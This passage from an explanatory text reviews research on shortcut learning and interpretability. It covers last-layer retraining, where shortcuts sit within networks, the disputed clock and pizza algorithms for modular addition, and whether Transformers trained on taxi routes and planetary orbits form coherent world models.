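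The last layer of such a network multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds the results. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut did not predict the answer.

| Dataset | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Average: before | Average: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
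| CelebA hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages, which approximate in-distribution accuracy, fell on all four datasets. The method also needs balanced examples, so someone has to know the shortcut.

The networks in the table started from pretrained weights, so they may have learned about birds or sentences before they were trained on data with the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that joined an easy digit to a harder picture, similar to Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images. When the digit always matched the answer in training, the networks got 0% on the worst group. A probe on the last convolutional layer could still identify the harder picture accurately when it was another digit or an item of clothing,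 but not when it was a car or truck. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the probe could identify all three kinds of picture. Simplicity bias can therefore stop a network from learning a feature well, but often it only stops the network from using the feature.

Retraining the last layer raised ResNet-50's shape bias only from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on restyled images had raised it to 81%. Most of the increase to 81% therefore required new features in earlier layers.

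Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining on skin images in which coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. On images without patches, retraining raised accuracy for malignant lesions from 64% to 86% but lowered it for benign lesions from 94% to 78%. Some of the units that the new layer relied on responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present. A new last layer can ignore a unit that detects only patches, but it cannot separate two features within one unit.

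After retraining, the network recognised 99% of malignant lesions with patches, a higher share than of those without. The researchers had pasted those patches in digitally because no real examples existed. The new layer may have learned to treat a pasted patch as a sign of cancer, in which case the balanced examples introduced a new shortcut.

### Where a shortcut sits

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether the shortcut is located in the last layer, as the large benefit of retraining that layer might suggest. They built hybrid networks by dividing each of four image architectures into six blocks of layers. Some blocks learned from data with a shortcut and the others from the same data without it, but all the blocks trained together so that they could adapt to one another. The researchers then measured how much of the extra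 error on clean test images came from each part of the network.

No single block accounted for the whole effect. The networks first encoded the clue and then lost the intended feature in later layers. The last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of that loss when the clue almost always matched the answer. For example, the shortcut in Waterbirds raised a small Transformer's error from 2.0% to 19.9%. Training only the last layer on clean data would remove about 69% of the increase, leaving an error of roughly 8%. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that much of the intended feature survives until the last layer.

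The layers that encoded the clue varied with the kind of clue. In the small Transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of a digit stamped on the corner of the image. When the clue was a person's sex in photographs labelled by hair colour, the fifth of the six blocks accounted for about 60% of the encoding in every architecture. A remedy aimed at particular layers would therefore have to suit the dataset and the network.

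### Two ways to add on a clock face

Identifying which features a network uses does not show how it combines them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The networks usually represent the numbers as points on circles. On a 12-hour circle, with 0 at an angle of 0° and each hour adding 30°, 10 lies at 300°, with coordinates (0.50, −0.87), and 3 lies at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

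The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. It does so by multiplying coordinates, using the rules

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

These give 0.87 and 0.50, the coordinates of the point at 30°, which is 1.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15° from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, after removing a full turn where needed, so both pairs get the answer 1. The network only has to work out which line through the centre the midpoint is closest to. It can do this without multiplying the inputs, but the method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 have the same midpoint, but their answers are 2 and 0.

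Zhong and colleagues trained networks on sums modulo 59. Each network represented numbers on several circles with different spacings, so one circle could compensate where another was inaccurate. The researchers then reduced the input representation to a single circle. In a network without ordinary attention, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for some differences between the two numbers, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's outputs, and the clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers, which is consistent with the clock algorithm.

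Later work disputes that the two networks use different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded both of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and analysed neurons in groups. The neurons in the supposed clock network arranged the inputs on the same filled disc as those in the pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one approximate method in both networks, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, a number below 15 that leaves remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 3 and 5 must be 8.

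The disagreement is partly about how much two procedures must differ to count as different algorithms. The clock and the pizza are different procedures that give the same right answers, but the evidence that training produces both is now weaker. Neither is a shortcut in the sense that matters to most users. An engineer can check all 3,481 possible additions modulo 59, so any remaining difference concerns only the strictest of the three meanings of "learned the intended solution".

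*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, compares small networks that each draw one picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced almost identical pictures but responded differently when the researchers changed individual weights. In an evolved network that drew a skull, some weights controlled meaningful features, such as how far the mouth opened. Changing individual weights in the network trained to draw the same skull tended to distort the picture in unrelated ways.

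This comparison shows that very differently organised networks can produce matching outputs, and the difference could matter when adapting a network to a new task. But it covers only a few pictures and tiny networks, so it is weak evidence about how large models are organised.

### Good predictions without a coherent map or law

In tasks such as navigation, the intended solution includes a model of the world the examples come from. For the 2024 paper *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. By two measures, the models had learned the map, since they almost always proposed legal turns and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity.

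The researchers then tested whether the models allowed the same next turns after two routes to the same intersection, given the same destination, and different continuations after routes to different intersections wherever the streets differed. The models often failed both tests. The street map that best fitted their directions contained roads that do not exist, some of them passing over other streets. When the researchers forced detours at 1% of turns, the success rate of the model trained on shortest routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

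A model trained on random journeys handled detours much better. This suggests that the failure depended heavily on the training data, since a model trained only on efficient routes learns little about recovering from a wrong turn. It also limits how far the results apply to Transformers in general.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. If the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's law of gravity, it should have needed only a little training to apply the law to new cases. But its force predictions were poor. The formulas that best described them bore little resemblance to Newton's law and differed between samples of solar systems.

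One reply is that predicting an orbit does not require the concept of force. A model can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. A model that has not learned Newton's law may therefore still have a coherent account of the motion. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 paper by Ziming Liu and colleagues, develops this point and attributes the failure to learn Newton's law to particular design choices. Their Transformers learned to fit ellipses when trained with continuous coordinates and some noise. When given only the most recent positions, the models developed internal representations of force. All of these models predicted orbits, so their accuracy could not have shown which account they had learned.

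### How far reverse engineering reaches

Researchers have given complete accounts only of small networks with narrow tasks, and even these can be contested, as the dispute over modular addition shows. Telling two candidate procedures apart is easier than discovering them. In the 2026 study of two small networks with identical outputs, the researchers could tell the networks apart by recording one unit, but only because they already knew both designs.

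In a large network, an inspector can usually test only a specific suspicion. If an engineer suspects that a pneumonia detector recognises the hospital, a probe can show whether a layer holds that information. The engineer can then remove it from the layer and see whether the diagnoses change. If the diagnoses stay the same, the network probably does not depend on the hospital information in that layer, although it may carry the same information by another route. The experiment also does not show whether the network uses the scanner, a chest drain or something nobody has thought of. Achara and colleagues' 2026 audit has the same limit. It can find several patterns of reliance within a dataset, but only for an attribute that the auditor has named.
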